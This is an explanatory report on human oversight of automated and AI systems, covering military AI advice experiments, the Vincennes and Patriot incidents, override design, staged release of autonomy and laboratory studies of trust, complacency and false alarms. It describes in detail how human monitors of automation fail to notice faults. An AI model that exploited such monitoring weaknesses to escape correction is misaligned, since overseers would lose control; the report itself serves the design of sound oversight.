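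A pilot who rarely glances at the agent and concentrates on the mission probably trusts it, but this behaviour does not show whether the trust is warranted. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to classify the measured trust as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. Slides on dogfight autonomy from NDIA, a US defence industry association, include a separate assessment of how reliable the AI has been in similar situations, which is also needed to judge whether trust is well calibrated.

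Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the AI's control was simulated. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The added trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

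Recording pilots' behaviour is worthwhile because what they say about trust may not predict it. In a study of aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, self-reported trust alone was not enough to predict their use of automation. Circumstances such as workload mattered more. Aviators followed the automation's prompts more often when their workload was higher, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a busy pilot to notice a bad decision.

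### More plans than anyone can check

The US Air Force has tested machine advice on a larger scale in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Three took place in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies worked beside military battle managers, the officers who decide which aircraft and other forces to send where. The third also included Canadian and British operators.

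Officials have reported large gains from AI tools in three experiments. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that the first experiment cut average decision time sevenfold. In the second, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that in the third, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced. People typically took about 19 minutes.

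These figures come from the Air Force's own summaries, which don't provide a dataset that outsiders can reanalyse. The comparison of 97 with 48 per cent is between the best machine results and typical human ones, and its meaning depends on who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The reported speeds are also not fully consistent. DVIDS describes machine plans as up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to less than one would save about 95 per cent of the time.

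The bigger gap, for anyone interested in overrides, is that speed, volume and validity measure the software's output and don't show what the operators did when a plan was bad. The Air Force could find out by planting flawed plans among the good ones and counting how many of each the operators rejected, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft.

The volume of advice alone could make such rejection difficult. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at 10 seconds each would take an officer almost 17 hours. The article also describes a case in which 70 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised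 this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid.

Nobody would read all the solutions, so software would rank them and show the officer a few. The officer could reject any of those, but the ranking would already have filtered out thousands of others, perhaps including the one the officer would have chosen. As with automated dosing, officers may have to exercise most of their control by setting limits beforehand.

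Frost said of the tools, "They're not perfect." She also predicted that teams of humans and machines would outperform either working alone, but the announced figures do not test this prediction. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that, after a larger experiment in May 2026, the officer in charge said "data analysis is ongoing" but early trends again showed faster decisions.

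### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case where rejecting a machine's output was as harmful as following a bad one. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

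The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Aegis held the correct data but did not tell the captain that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew had to infer this from the altitude, code and route.

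The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct system data, but this differs from algorithm aversion in the West Point experiment, where every participant saw an explicit recommendation. If the crew had dismissed a clear message that the aircraft was civilian, the Navy would have needed to find out why they distrusted the system. A crew that misreads or misreports correct data needs a display that clearly shows when an aircraft is climbing, and a habit of checking spoken reports against the screen.

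Excessive reliance on automation also contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, both involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses Patriot and Aegis as a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias.

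People taking a survey alone are not bound by military procedures on when to trust an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures required soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the commanders who set those procedures would have caused any resulting error. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. For example, researchers could have one crew member report that an aircraft is descending while another's screen shows it climbing, then record how often the team leader asks to see the screen before deciding whether to fire.

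## Does the power to override make people trust a system?

People are more willing to use an automated system when they can overrule it, but they can rely on a system without trusting it. The evidence on use comes mainly from forecasting experiments, and the evidence on trust comes mainly from interviews with people in research, software, clinics and offices. Very little of either comes from mines, treatment plants or military simulations.

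### What developers say about the choice to disagree

Sanderson and colleagues interviewed their 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Each participant read a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary principles for AI ethics and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work. Three interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, what the participant had done about it, and which tools would have helped. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

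Contestability, one of the eight principles, means that people significantly affected by a system should have a timely way to challenge its use or output. It came up in 8 of the 21 interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety and 18 for transparency and explainability. One participant said it can be very hard to get people to trust a system that tells them what to do and "does not give them the choice to disagree".

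This is a developer's impression of how users react. The participant said that compulsion makes trust hard to win, but that doesn't mean a choice is enough to win it. Sanderson and colleagues go further in their discussion and describe contestability as critical for building trust in AI. But they did not interview users about the systems or measure anyone's trust before and after an override became available. All the participants worked for one organisation and had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues. The developer's remark also isn't tied to any particular industry.

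Another participant described a system that flagged high-risk patients. Through a defined process, clinicians could add patients the system had not flagged to the next stage of clinical review but, as described, could not remove those it had. Wrongly removing a patient might leave that person without care, which is worse than an unnecessary addition that takes up some of their colleagues' time. A water company could copy the idea by letting any operator raise a disinfectant dose within a safe range but requiring a second person's agreement to lower it.

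The participant did not claim that this process made doctors trust the system. In first meetings, they said, nobody seemed to ask how well the algorithm predicted. People wanted to see the interface and look at a couple of patients' risk profiles. The participant's team had sometimes chosen a slightly less accurate model because its reasoning was easier to explain. A doctor who can follow a prediction has some basis for rejecting it. But another participant doubted that clients could evaluate or contest a system's output even with an explanation, in which case they would be guessing if they disagreed with it.

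People may also want someone to have an override without wanting it themselves. Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Interface*, analysed 269 statements from interviews and focus groups about video analytics, held in places such as universities, police agencies, detention facilities and shops. Participants preferred systems that support human judgement and keep people in charge, but they did not want every user to have free access to the settings. They expected designated staff to control the core configuration. Similarly, drivers on a haul road might trust driverless trucks more because a trained controller, rather than any passing driver, can redirect the trucks.

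### Letting people adjust a forecast

An experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether a small amount of control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In the design described by Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, participants predicted a student's percentile rank. One group had to choose between using only an algorithm's predictions and using only their own judgement. Others had the same choice, but could adjust the algorithm's predictions up or down by 10, 5 or 2 percentage points if they chose it.

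Participants who could adjust the algorithm's predictions were more likely to choose it, even when they could make only tiny adjustments. Those who made adjustments did worse than the algorithm would have alone, but better than people who relied only on their own judgement. The article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and describes the lesson as tentative.

The effect of the smallest adjustment suggests that participants were not mainly attracted by the power to correct errors. If the algorithm predicts a rank of 70 for a student whose true rank is 50, a 2-point adjustment can only reduce the error from 20 points to 18. In the dosing example, an operator who could change the model's 28 milligrams per litre by only 2 would reach 30 when the water needed 40. She might like the model better for having had a say, but the water would still be badly underdosed.

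Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, also found that uptake rose when people could intervene, while the accuracy of the resulting decisions fell. Whether an override helps or hurts accuracy depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose an algorithm used alone is wrong by 10 points on average, people's own forecasts by 16, and algorithmic forecasts that people have adjusted by 11. Allowing adjustments then adds 1 point of error if people would otherwise have used the algorithm unchanged, but removes 5 if they would otherwise have relied on their own forecasts.

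| Arrangement | Share using the algorithm | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no adjustment | 40% | 13.6 points |
| Voluntary, with adjustment | 80% | 12.0 points |
| Compulsory, no adjustment | 100% | 10.0 points |

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts makes those forecasts less accurate. When people are free to refuse the algorithm, however, it improves the overall result because many more of them use it. If an employer can make everyone use the algorithm, allowing adjustments only makes the forecasts worse. This holds as long as the algorithm keeps performing as it did in the past, which researchers can ensure in a laboratory but nobody can guarantee when the algorithm is forecasting conditions in a river.

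In most plants, the use of an automated system is neither fully voluntary nor fully compulsory. An employer can install a dosing model and tell staff to use it, but operators who dislike it can switch it off. Anything that makes staff willing to keep a system on benefits the plant more when they can easily abandon it.

A plant may be able to get operators to use its software more without giving them any control over it. In a preliminary study that Behavioral Scientist also describes, Dietvorst asked people what would make them switch from their own judgement to an algorithm. They tended to compare the algorithm's accuracy with the target they had to reach for a bonus, rather than with their own weaker record. When the algorithm was the default and they were asked what would make them switch away from it, they used it substantially more and did better at the task. A move from advisory to closed-loop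 mode changes the default in the same way, so a rise in use after such a move is not evidence that operators have come to trust the software.

### What the Mercury astronauts asked for

NASA recruited test pilots as the first American astronauts, although the Mercury capsule was largely automatic and a chimpanzee had flown in it first. The pilots disliked being passengers. According to Behavioral Scientist, they asked for a window, control of the rocket, and manual control of the thrusters that turned the capsule. NASA refused them control of the rocket but gave them the window and a manual override for the thrusters and re-entry, leaving the automatic systems in place.

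The override caused problems early on. On the first crewed flight, Alan Shepard tested the manual control and then forgot to turn it off when he reactivated the automatic system, which wasted fuel. On a later flight, Scott Carpenter left both systems on for ten minutes. He ran out of fuel during re-entry and came down 250 miles from his target. Both times, the transfer of control failed, and the manual and automatic systems fired the thrusters at once.

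The same override also helped bring two astronauts home. When John Glenn's automatic system began wasting fuel by turning the capsule back and forth, he switched to manual. He tried the automatic system again before re-entry and found that it worked with a slight error, which he corrected by hand. On the last Mercury flight, the automatic system failed, and Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule and fired the braking rockets himself.

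Glenn's behaviour comes close to calibrated trust. He stopped using the automation when it failed, tested it again when he needed it, and then relied on it while watching through the window. A limit like the one in the forecasting experiment, which allowed only slight changes to the automatic setting, might have satisfied pilots who wanted to feel involved, but Cooper needed full control to fly the capsule home. Designers who restrict an override to prevent needless meddling therefore need to provide a separate way to take over completely when the equipment fails.

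### Releasing the human in stages

Staged release is a way to build trust from evidence. At first the system only recommends, and a person carries out the decision. Next it acts after a person approves, and finally it acts by itself under supervision. At each stage, staff gather the evidence they need before giving the system more freedom.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The study is mainly about generative AI in software engineering, but one participant was a consultant who had worked on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies. He said that people should always be in the loop at the start and that some functions could later move to a human on the loop. He thought that as confidence in the system grew, the industry could see how to "incrementally release the human".

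He also said his customers imagined an operator pressing a button and an underwater vehicle going off to complete its mission. He told them this vision would have to be broken into some 250 parts, and that they had to take each one seriously. On one project, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled test cycle. In a later controlled test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe kill switch. He blamed the missed tests, not autonomy as such. The engineers' confidence was based on an earlier version of the vehicle that had less autonomy.

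A water plant that wanted to release its dosing model in stages might collect the following evidence.

| Stage | Who carries out the decision | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | The operator sets the dose | The model's doses match jar tests at least as well as the operators' own doses do, in clear water, storms and the spring thaw |
| Act with approval | The software, once the operator accepts | Operators reject most of the bad doses that trainers plant in a simulator, and a rejected dose never reaches the pump |
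| Act under supervision | The software, unless the operator intervenes | To stay at this stage: every shift can take over within the time available, and the model still passes its tests after each update |

At the first stage, operators should write down their own dose before they see the model's. Otherwise the two may match closely because the operators anchored on the model's dose.

The evidence takes time to gather. Suppose the plant's staff want to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one recommendation in 100 is seriously wrong. They would need to see 299 sound recommendations in a row, because a model that went wrong once in 100 times would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). That would take about ten months at one recommendation a day, or just over a day at one every five minutes. But the calculation assumes that each recommendation is a separate test,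 and doses recommended five minutes apart are not, because they are based on nearly the same water. Good doses on a dry day in July also don't show how the model will perform during the thaw. Staff should therefore count the conditions that the model has handled as well as the decisions it has made.

Supervised use cannot supply all the evidence when failures must be extremely rare. A software architect in the same study was working towards driver-assistance systems that fail no more than once in 100 million hours. By the same reasoning, demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. The architect said the field lacked the methods to make such assurances, so he planned to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases.

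Another reason the move from approval to supervision is the riskiest step is that managers may mistake the combined record of the model and its operators for the model's own. Suppose the model makes 300 recommendations in a year, ten of them bad, and operators reject eight of the ten. The plant's records then show only two bad doses, and managers may conclude that the model is ready to act by itself. If operators who only watch catch half the bad doses, five will get through, even though the model has not changed.

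Systems sometimes move to the next stage for reasons other than growing trust. Google switched to direct AI control of its data-centre cooling partly for convenience. Law or company policy can also keep a system at its current stage, however good its record is. A bank in the study by Bosch and colleagues requires a human in the loop for every AI system. A practitioner in defence surveillance told them that national law, rather than technical capability, prevented systems from making lethal decisions with a human only on the loop.

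### Trust without an override

People may come to trust a system more because of other people than because they can override it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, five of them as job applicants.

Practitioners stressed users' trust in the team behind a system. One said this trust forms before the system exists, while users and developers are designing it together. Others said users trust a system more when other users report good experiences, or when an expert in the field confirms its advice. Certification could help too, but several people subject to decisions said it depended on who issued the certificate. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that these relationships seem to matter more than the system's technical features.

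That ranking comes from interviews with 14 people, not from an experiment comparing the two influences. Like the CSIRO developers, the practitioners were describing other people's trust, and the study did not interview anyone as a user of the systems. Still, the finding is plausible for a control room. An operator may give a dosing model a fair trial because a respected colleague helped test it, or because she can phone the engineer who built it and get a straight answer. She might keep the model on for those reasons even if she never used the override.

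Some interviewees said that trust matters only when a task is too complex for a person to judge the recommendation. If they are right, overrides and trust are useful in different situations. An operator who can run a jar test doesn't need to trust the model's dose, because she can check it and overrule it. But if she can't tell whether a schedule for 40 pumps is good, she has to either trust it or refuse it, and the power to override doesn't help her decide.

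People affected by an automated decision usually can't override it. Those whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to respond to the AI, and one wished to "negotiate" with it. Without that ability, they felt excluded or reduced to statistics. But one interviewee distrusted decisions made jointly by people and machines, because nobody had defined who did what or whose view took priority, and would have preferred either a human or a machine to decide alone. An override can therefore reassure the person who holds it while making the system harder for everyone else to predict. On a haul road, a light-vehicle driver has to know whether a truck will keep to the path shown on the screen or a controller may change it at the last moment.

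People may also trust a system because it has a proven record. One CSIRO participant thought people need explanation and transparency only until they know that a system works most of the time. A practitioner in the Sorbonne study similarly said that people use cars and aircraft without knowing how they work inside. In the study by Bosch and colleagues, a developer of crew-planning software for airlines said that it is important to keep measuring the outcome. His customers had used optimisation software for decades without being able to see how it reached its answers.

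All three argued that people can do without explanations, but none of them said the same about overrides. Passengers who know nothing about jet engines still expect a pilot who can take over from the autopilot.

A system's track record also builds up much faster for some tasks than for others. The crew-planning developer found AI most valuable for recovering from disruptions, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. Mine staff could soon learn whether their trucks brake properly for obstacles. Operators at the Alberta water plant would need far longer to learn whether the doses were right, because overdosing affects the filters slowly, and they would have to rely on an override to protect the plant in the meantime.

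Even a good record leaves an operator uncertain about the case in front of her. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time and a person who is right 65 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and each question has only two possible answers, they will disagree on about 43 per cent of questions, and the algorithm will be right in 62 per cent of those disagreements. The person would do better to defer to it every time, unless she can recognise the other 38 per cent. An operator who has just looked at the river may be able to, but she cannot tell from the model's record alone whether it is wrong this time.

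### Telling earned trust from reassurance

An override builds calibrated trust if people use it to learn when the system is reliable and then rely on the system accordingly. If its presence makes them more comfortable regardless of how good the system is, it provides only reassurance. As an extreme case, Behavioral Scientist asks whether a stop button in a self-driving car would have to be connected to anything. A dummy button might persuade nervous passengers to get into a dangerous car as easily as a safe one.

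A working override can still give people little control if using it is too much trouble. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems. Doctors and radiologists treated checking and overruling the AI as a normal part of their job. A recruiting director, by contrast, said his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why, so choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". In a restaurant chain, the crew followed the AI's schedule for a while after each visit to check compliance, then went back to their own way of working.

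One practitioner in Vereschak and colleagues' study warned that a user may follow a system simply because there is no other solution. Managers who looked only at the recruiting team's choices might therefore wrongly conclude that its members trusted the AI. Self-reported trust, in turn, may not predict what people do, as the research on military aviators found.

Override logs could make this problem worse if they require a reason for every rejection but none for an acceptance, because agreeing is then easier. Plant managers can reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason after one in 20 acceptances, chosen at random. They can also occasionally ask operators to write down their own dose before seeing the model's. If the two often differ widely but operators accept the model's dose anyway, managers should find out whether operators are convinced by the model's doses or are avoiding an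 argument.

The most direct test is to vary the quality of the system and see whether people notice. Trainers could do this in a simulator, where bad doses harm nobody. They give some operators a sound dosing model and others one that goes wrong after storms. For each simulated shift, operators choose between the model and manual control. In each group, half the operators can override individual doses, while the rest must accept every dose if they choose the model. After enough shifts for operators to learn from the results, the trainers count how often they still choose the model. The percentages below are invented to show the two patterns.

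| Condition | Shifts with the sound model | Shifts with the faulty model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Override that earns calibrated trust | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Override that only reassures | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

Both kinds of override raise the use of the sound model from 60 to 85 per cent, so a trial also needs a faulty model to tell them apart. Operators with calibrated trust use their overrides to compare doses, discover the fault and switch to manual control. Reassured operators feel safe, so they use the faulty model more than they would without an override.

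Operators who have discovered the fault might sensibly keep using the model in dry weather and override it after storms. That would raise their use of the faulty model and look like reassurance. The trainers should therefore also count how many bad doses and how many good doses operators reject. An operator who rejects 18 of 20 bad doses and 2 of 20 good ones has learned when to rely on the model. One who rejects 3 of each may feel in control but is not telling good doses from bad.

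A working plant cannot give its operators a faulty model to test their trust, but it can record how often they check the model it uses. If their trust is calibrated, they should take more hand samples and run more jar tests after a storm, a meter fault or a software update than in steady weeks. If checks fall by the same amount in all conditions after the plant introduces an override, the override is probably reassuring operators without helping them judge the model. The plant would first need to rule out other causes, such as a storm that left the operator on duty too busy to take samples.

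## When do operators step in, and why do they sometimes fail to?

An operator should override an automated decision when leaving it alone would cost more, on average, than changing it. Suppose the decision has a probability p of being wrong. Leaving a wrong decision alone does harm H, and overturning a right one costs C. On average, leaving the decision alone costs p × H and overriding it costs (1 − p) × C, so the operator should override when

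p > C / (C + H)

If H is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The operator should then step in even when she thinks the decision is probably right.

With such a low threshold, most justified overrides can be unnecessary. Suppose a dosing model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 days. The river is brown on 60 of those 100 days, and on 297 of the 9,900 days when the model is right. The model is wrong on 60 of the 357 brown days, or 17 per cent. This is above the threshold, so the operator should override on every brown day, even though the model's dose would have been fine five times out of six. A manager who counted only the unnecessary overrides might wrongly conclude that she had poor judgement.

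The formula assumes that an override prevents all the harm. If half the badly dosed water has already passed the injection point, an override can prevent only half of H, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), or 17 per cent.

The operator may also be able to check before she decides, and checking helps most when p is near the threshold. At 9 per cent, either choice leads to an average loss of about 0.9, so a test that settles the question is worth running if it adds a loss of less than 0.9. At 1 per cent, leaving the dose alone leads to an average loss of only 0.1, so a test that adds a loss of 0.5 is not worth running.

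Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, built this third option into a computer model of an operator who receives an AI's warnings of a disaster. On a scale where anything above 100 is a catastrophe, one simulated operator lets the process run if she judges it to be at 60 or below, stops it above 75, and takes another reading in between. The best limits depended on how fast the hazard developed and how often the AI raised false alarms or missed a danger. No people took part, so the model is a guide to sensible strategies, not evidence of what operators do. In the model, a check is also pointless when there is no time for one. An operator who has ten minutes to veto a dose but needs longer for a jar test is in that position.

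### Choosing between manual and automatic control

Operators rarely know the value of p. Researchers have studied how they decide without it by having them run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where they could choose between manual and automatic control.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the task John Lee and Neville Moray used in their first study, published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

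Lee and Moray modelled a person's trust after each trial as depending on her trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. Suppose 60 per cent (an invented figure) of any change in trust carries over to the next trial. A fault that lowers her trust rating by 3 points then leaves it 1.8 points lower one trial later and 1.1 points lower two trials later, although the pump is working again. An operator may therefore keep overriding a controller for some time after engineers have repaired it.

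John Lee (1992) reported four experiments with the simulated plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and he and Moray published a journal article on the subject in 1994. They found that people's choice between automatic and manual control depended on how much they trusted the controller compared with how confident they were in their own manual control. For example, an operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 8 will tend to take over, while a newcomer who rates them at 5 and 3 will tend to leave the controller on, even though she trusts it less.

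A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Each person's bias was a fixed leaning towards manual or automatic control, which a further experiment linked to general attitudes to automation. These figures are high for human behaviour, but part of the fit comes from allowing for each person's habits. Predicting when people take over also does not show that they took over at the right time. The comparison of trust with self-confidence leaves out H and C, and an operator can be wrong about the controller, herself or both.

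Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators were quicker to take control than to give it back. They switched to manual when a fault disabled the automatic controller, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made manual control difficult. Operators persisted with manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain the difference. A plant that trains its operators to take over should therefore also train them to recognise when their own control is failing.

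### Muir and Moray, and two replications

In 1996 Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between people's trust in automation and their use of it. Participants did the job by hand when they distrusted the automation, and they watched it less closely the more they trusted it.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with two groups of Japanese students. Participants had to heat milk to between 70 and 85°C. Cooler milk went back for another pass, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. They could set the pump themselves or let it adjust automatically. In some sessions the pump delivered exactly what the controller requested, in others it delivered 10 per cent too much, and in others it varied at random. The displayed flow rate was either accurate, 10 per cent too high or randomly wrong,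 which gave nine combinations.

| | Original study | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Share of time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust and automatic use | High | 0.31 | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |

The link between trust and use was much weaker in the replications. One reason may be that six of the nine people in the first replication never changed modes. Three always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic, so a change in their trust could not affect their choice. In the second replication, participants used the automatic pump 31 per cent of the time when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and 25 per cent when their self-confidence was higher. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, but the gap is small and the 90 sessions compared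 came from only ten people.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the published version of the first replication as a failure. That version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), was mainly about how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that early trust rested on faith in how the machine would cope in future, whereas the replication found that it rested on how dependable the machine seemed. The replication still found a link between trust and use, though a weaker one, so the "failed" label shouldn't count as a refutation of that link.

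In the second replication, the planted error that did the most damage to production did not significantly reduce participants' overall trust in the pump. The pump delivered 10 per cent too much, and participants successfully pasteurised about 84 per cent of the milk with it, compared with 90 per cent when the pump was accurate. They lost trust when the display fluctuated at random, although this had no significant effect on production. This should worry anyone who relies on operators to notice faults, because participants reacted to readings that looked wrong but tolerated a steady error that reduced production.

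Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, ran two process-control experiments and found that trust was related to handing over tasks to both automated and human partners, but less strongly when the partner was human. An operator may therefore react more strongly to losing trust in a dosing model than to a similar loss of trust in a colleague.

Students in all these experiments could switch modes without personal consequences, and bad batches in the milk simulation harmed nobody. The results support the idea that operators compare the machine with themselves, but they are not enough to predict precisely when a water plant's staff will take over.

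### What prompts an intervention

Cases from mines, water plants and other control rooms suggest five common reasons to step in.

| Trigger | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | A tank's high-level alarm sounds | The alarm may be false, or may rely on the same faulty sensor as the controller |
| A conflict with an independent measurement | A jar test points to a higher dose than the model's | The sample may come from water that is no longer typical |
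| Conditions outside the system's range | The spring thaw brings water that the model has rarely met | The operator may not know the range |
| Local knowledge | A driver radios that a haul road is wet | The information may be out of date, or already in the data |
| A goal the system was not given | A supervisor wants a pump kept idle while a colleague works nearby | One person's goal may conflict with another's |

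The first four triggers raise the operator's estimate of p. A missing goal is different because the software may have made the best decision by its own measure. If a dosing model minimises chemical costs on a day when the town's hospital needs unusually clear water, more river data will not improve the dose, so someone has to change the objective or keep overriding the result.

Sometimes the controller itself delays the operator's intervention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a leak that slowly grows, and the controller keeps the level steady by raising the pump's speed by 5 percentage points an hour. If the pump starts at 60 per cent, it reaches full speed after eight hours. The level looks normal until then, and starts to fall once the pump can't run any faster. An operator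 who watched only the level would have lost eight hours in which to find the leak.

Bainbridge proposed that the automation also monitor for unusual movements in the variables it controls. In this case, an alarm on the pump's speed could sound after an hour or two. She reported no test of the proposal, but engineers could test it fairly easily by simulating leaks and measuring how much earlier operators find them with the alarm.

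### Fading attention and past reliability

Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the basic monitoring for rare faults. But somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail, and an operator is unlikely to check a system that has worked acceptably for months.

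Making operators write down readings does not necessarily keep them attentive, since people can copy numbers without thinking about them. It might be better to have them log a prediction of the next reading or the reason for a change, which would be hard to do without looking at the process. Rotating staff every half-hour would also fit the research on vigilance, although each new operator would need time to catch up.

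High reliability makes the problem worse because people watch trusted automation less. Lee, like Muir and Moray, found that participants monitored untrusted controllers more often. Watching trusted automation less is sensible, up to a point. Suppose danger is present 2 per cent of the time, and an alarm detects 90 per cent of dangers but also sounds during 15 per cent of safe periods. When the alarm is silent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.24 per cent, so an operator has good reason to relax a little.

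Venger and Dozortsev's model shows what happens if she relaxes completely. When no alarm has sounded, the simulated operator raises her limit for carrying on according to how much she trusts the AI not to miss a danger:

new limit = old limit + trust × (100 − old limit)

With a limit of 60 and trust of 0.5, the operator carries on up to 80. With trust of 1, she carries on to 100, so she never intervenes without an alarm and also misses every danger that the AI misses.

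Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this kind of monitoring failure in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a simulated flying task tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants had little reason to keep checking it, and they missed more of its failures than when its reliability alternated between high and low.

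Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Managers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors in a simulator and telling staff that they have done so. The West Point researchers planted wrong advice in their aircraft task to measure the cadets, not to train them. The 1993 experiment is evidence that varying reliability can help people notice failures in a laboratory, but testing whether simulator faults improve monitoring at work would take a separate trial.

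People may also learn too little from the errors they catch. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried 40 times to remember which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they received advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and wrong advice reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. Similarly, an operator who spots a bad dose in time may give the error less thought than if cloudy water had reached the town, even though the model made the same error. Reviewing caught errors as seriously as uncaught ones might correct this, but the experiment did not test it.

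### Workload and false alarms

Participants in the 1993 experiment had little trouble noticing failures when monitoring was their only job, but they struggled when they also had to track the target and manage the fuel. Similarly, the trainee at Wilpinjong missed one bulldozer because he was looking for a fault on another.

Laboratory evidence therefore gives some support to having one person do nothing but monitor. But this is expensive, and a person who monitors for a whole shift runs into the half-hour limit. Limiting the number of machines per operator is a compromise. The loader crews at Northparkes did this because they were tired, and nobody tested whether they then noticed more faults.

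False alarms add to the workload and make true alarms less convincing. In one setting of Venger and Dozortsev's simulation, the AI has a 15 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at each step and a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger. If danger is present in 20 steps out of 1,000 (an assumption added here), the AI raises 18 true alarms and 147 false ones, so only 11 per cent of its alarms are true. If the operator should act whenever the chance of danger is above 9 per cent, she should still act on every alarm, but she may well stop responding when eight in nine are false.

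Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15 to 5 per cent would leave 49 false alarms beside the 18 true ones, so 27 per cent of alarms would be true. Engineers can't achieve this just by making the alarm less sensitive, because it would then miss more dangers. They need a second measurement or a better model. Bainbridge also suggested analysing alarms to direct operators to the right part of the plant, since a mass of flashing red lights confuses them. A plant would have to observe its operators to learn how far a lower false-alarm rate improves their responses.

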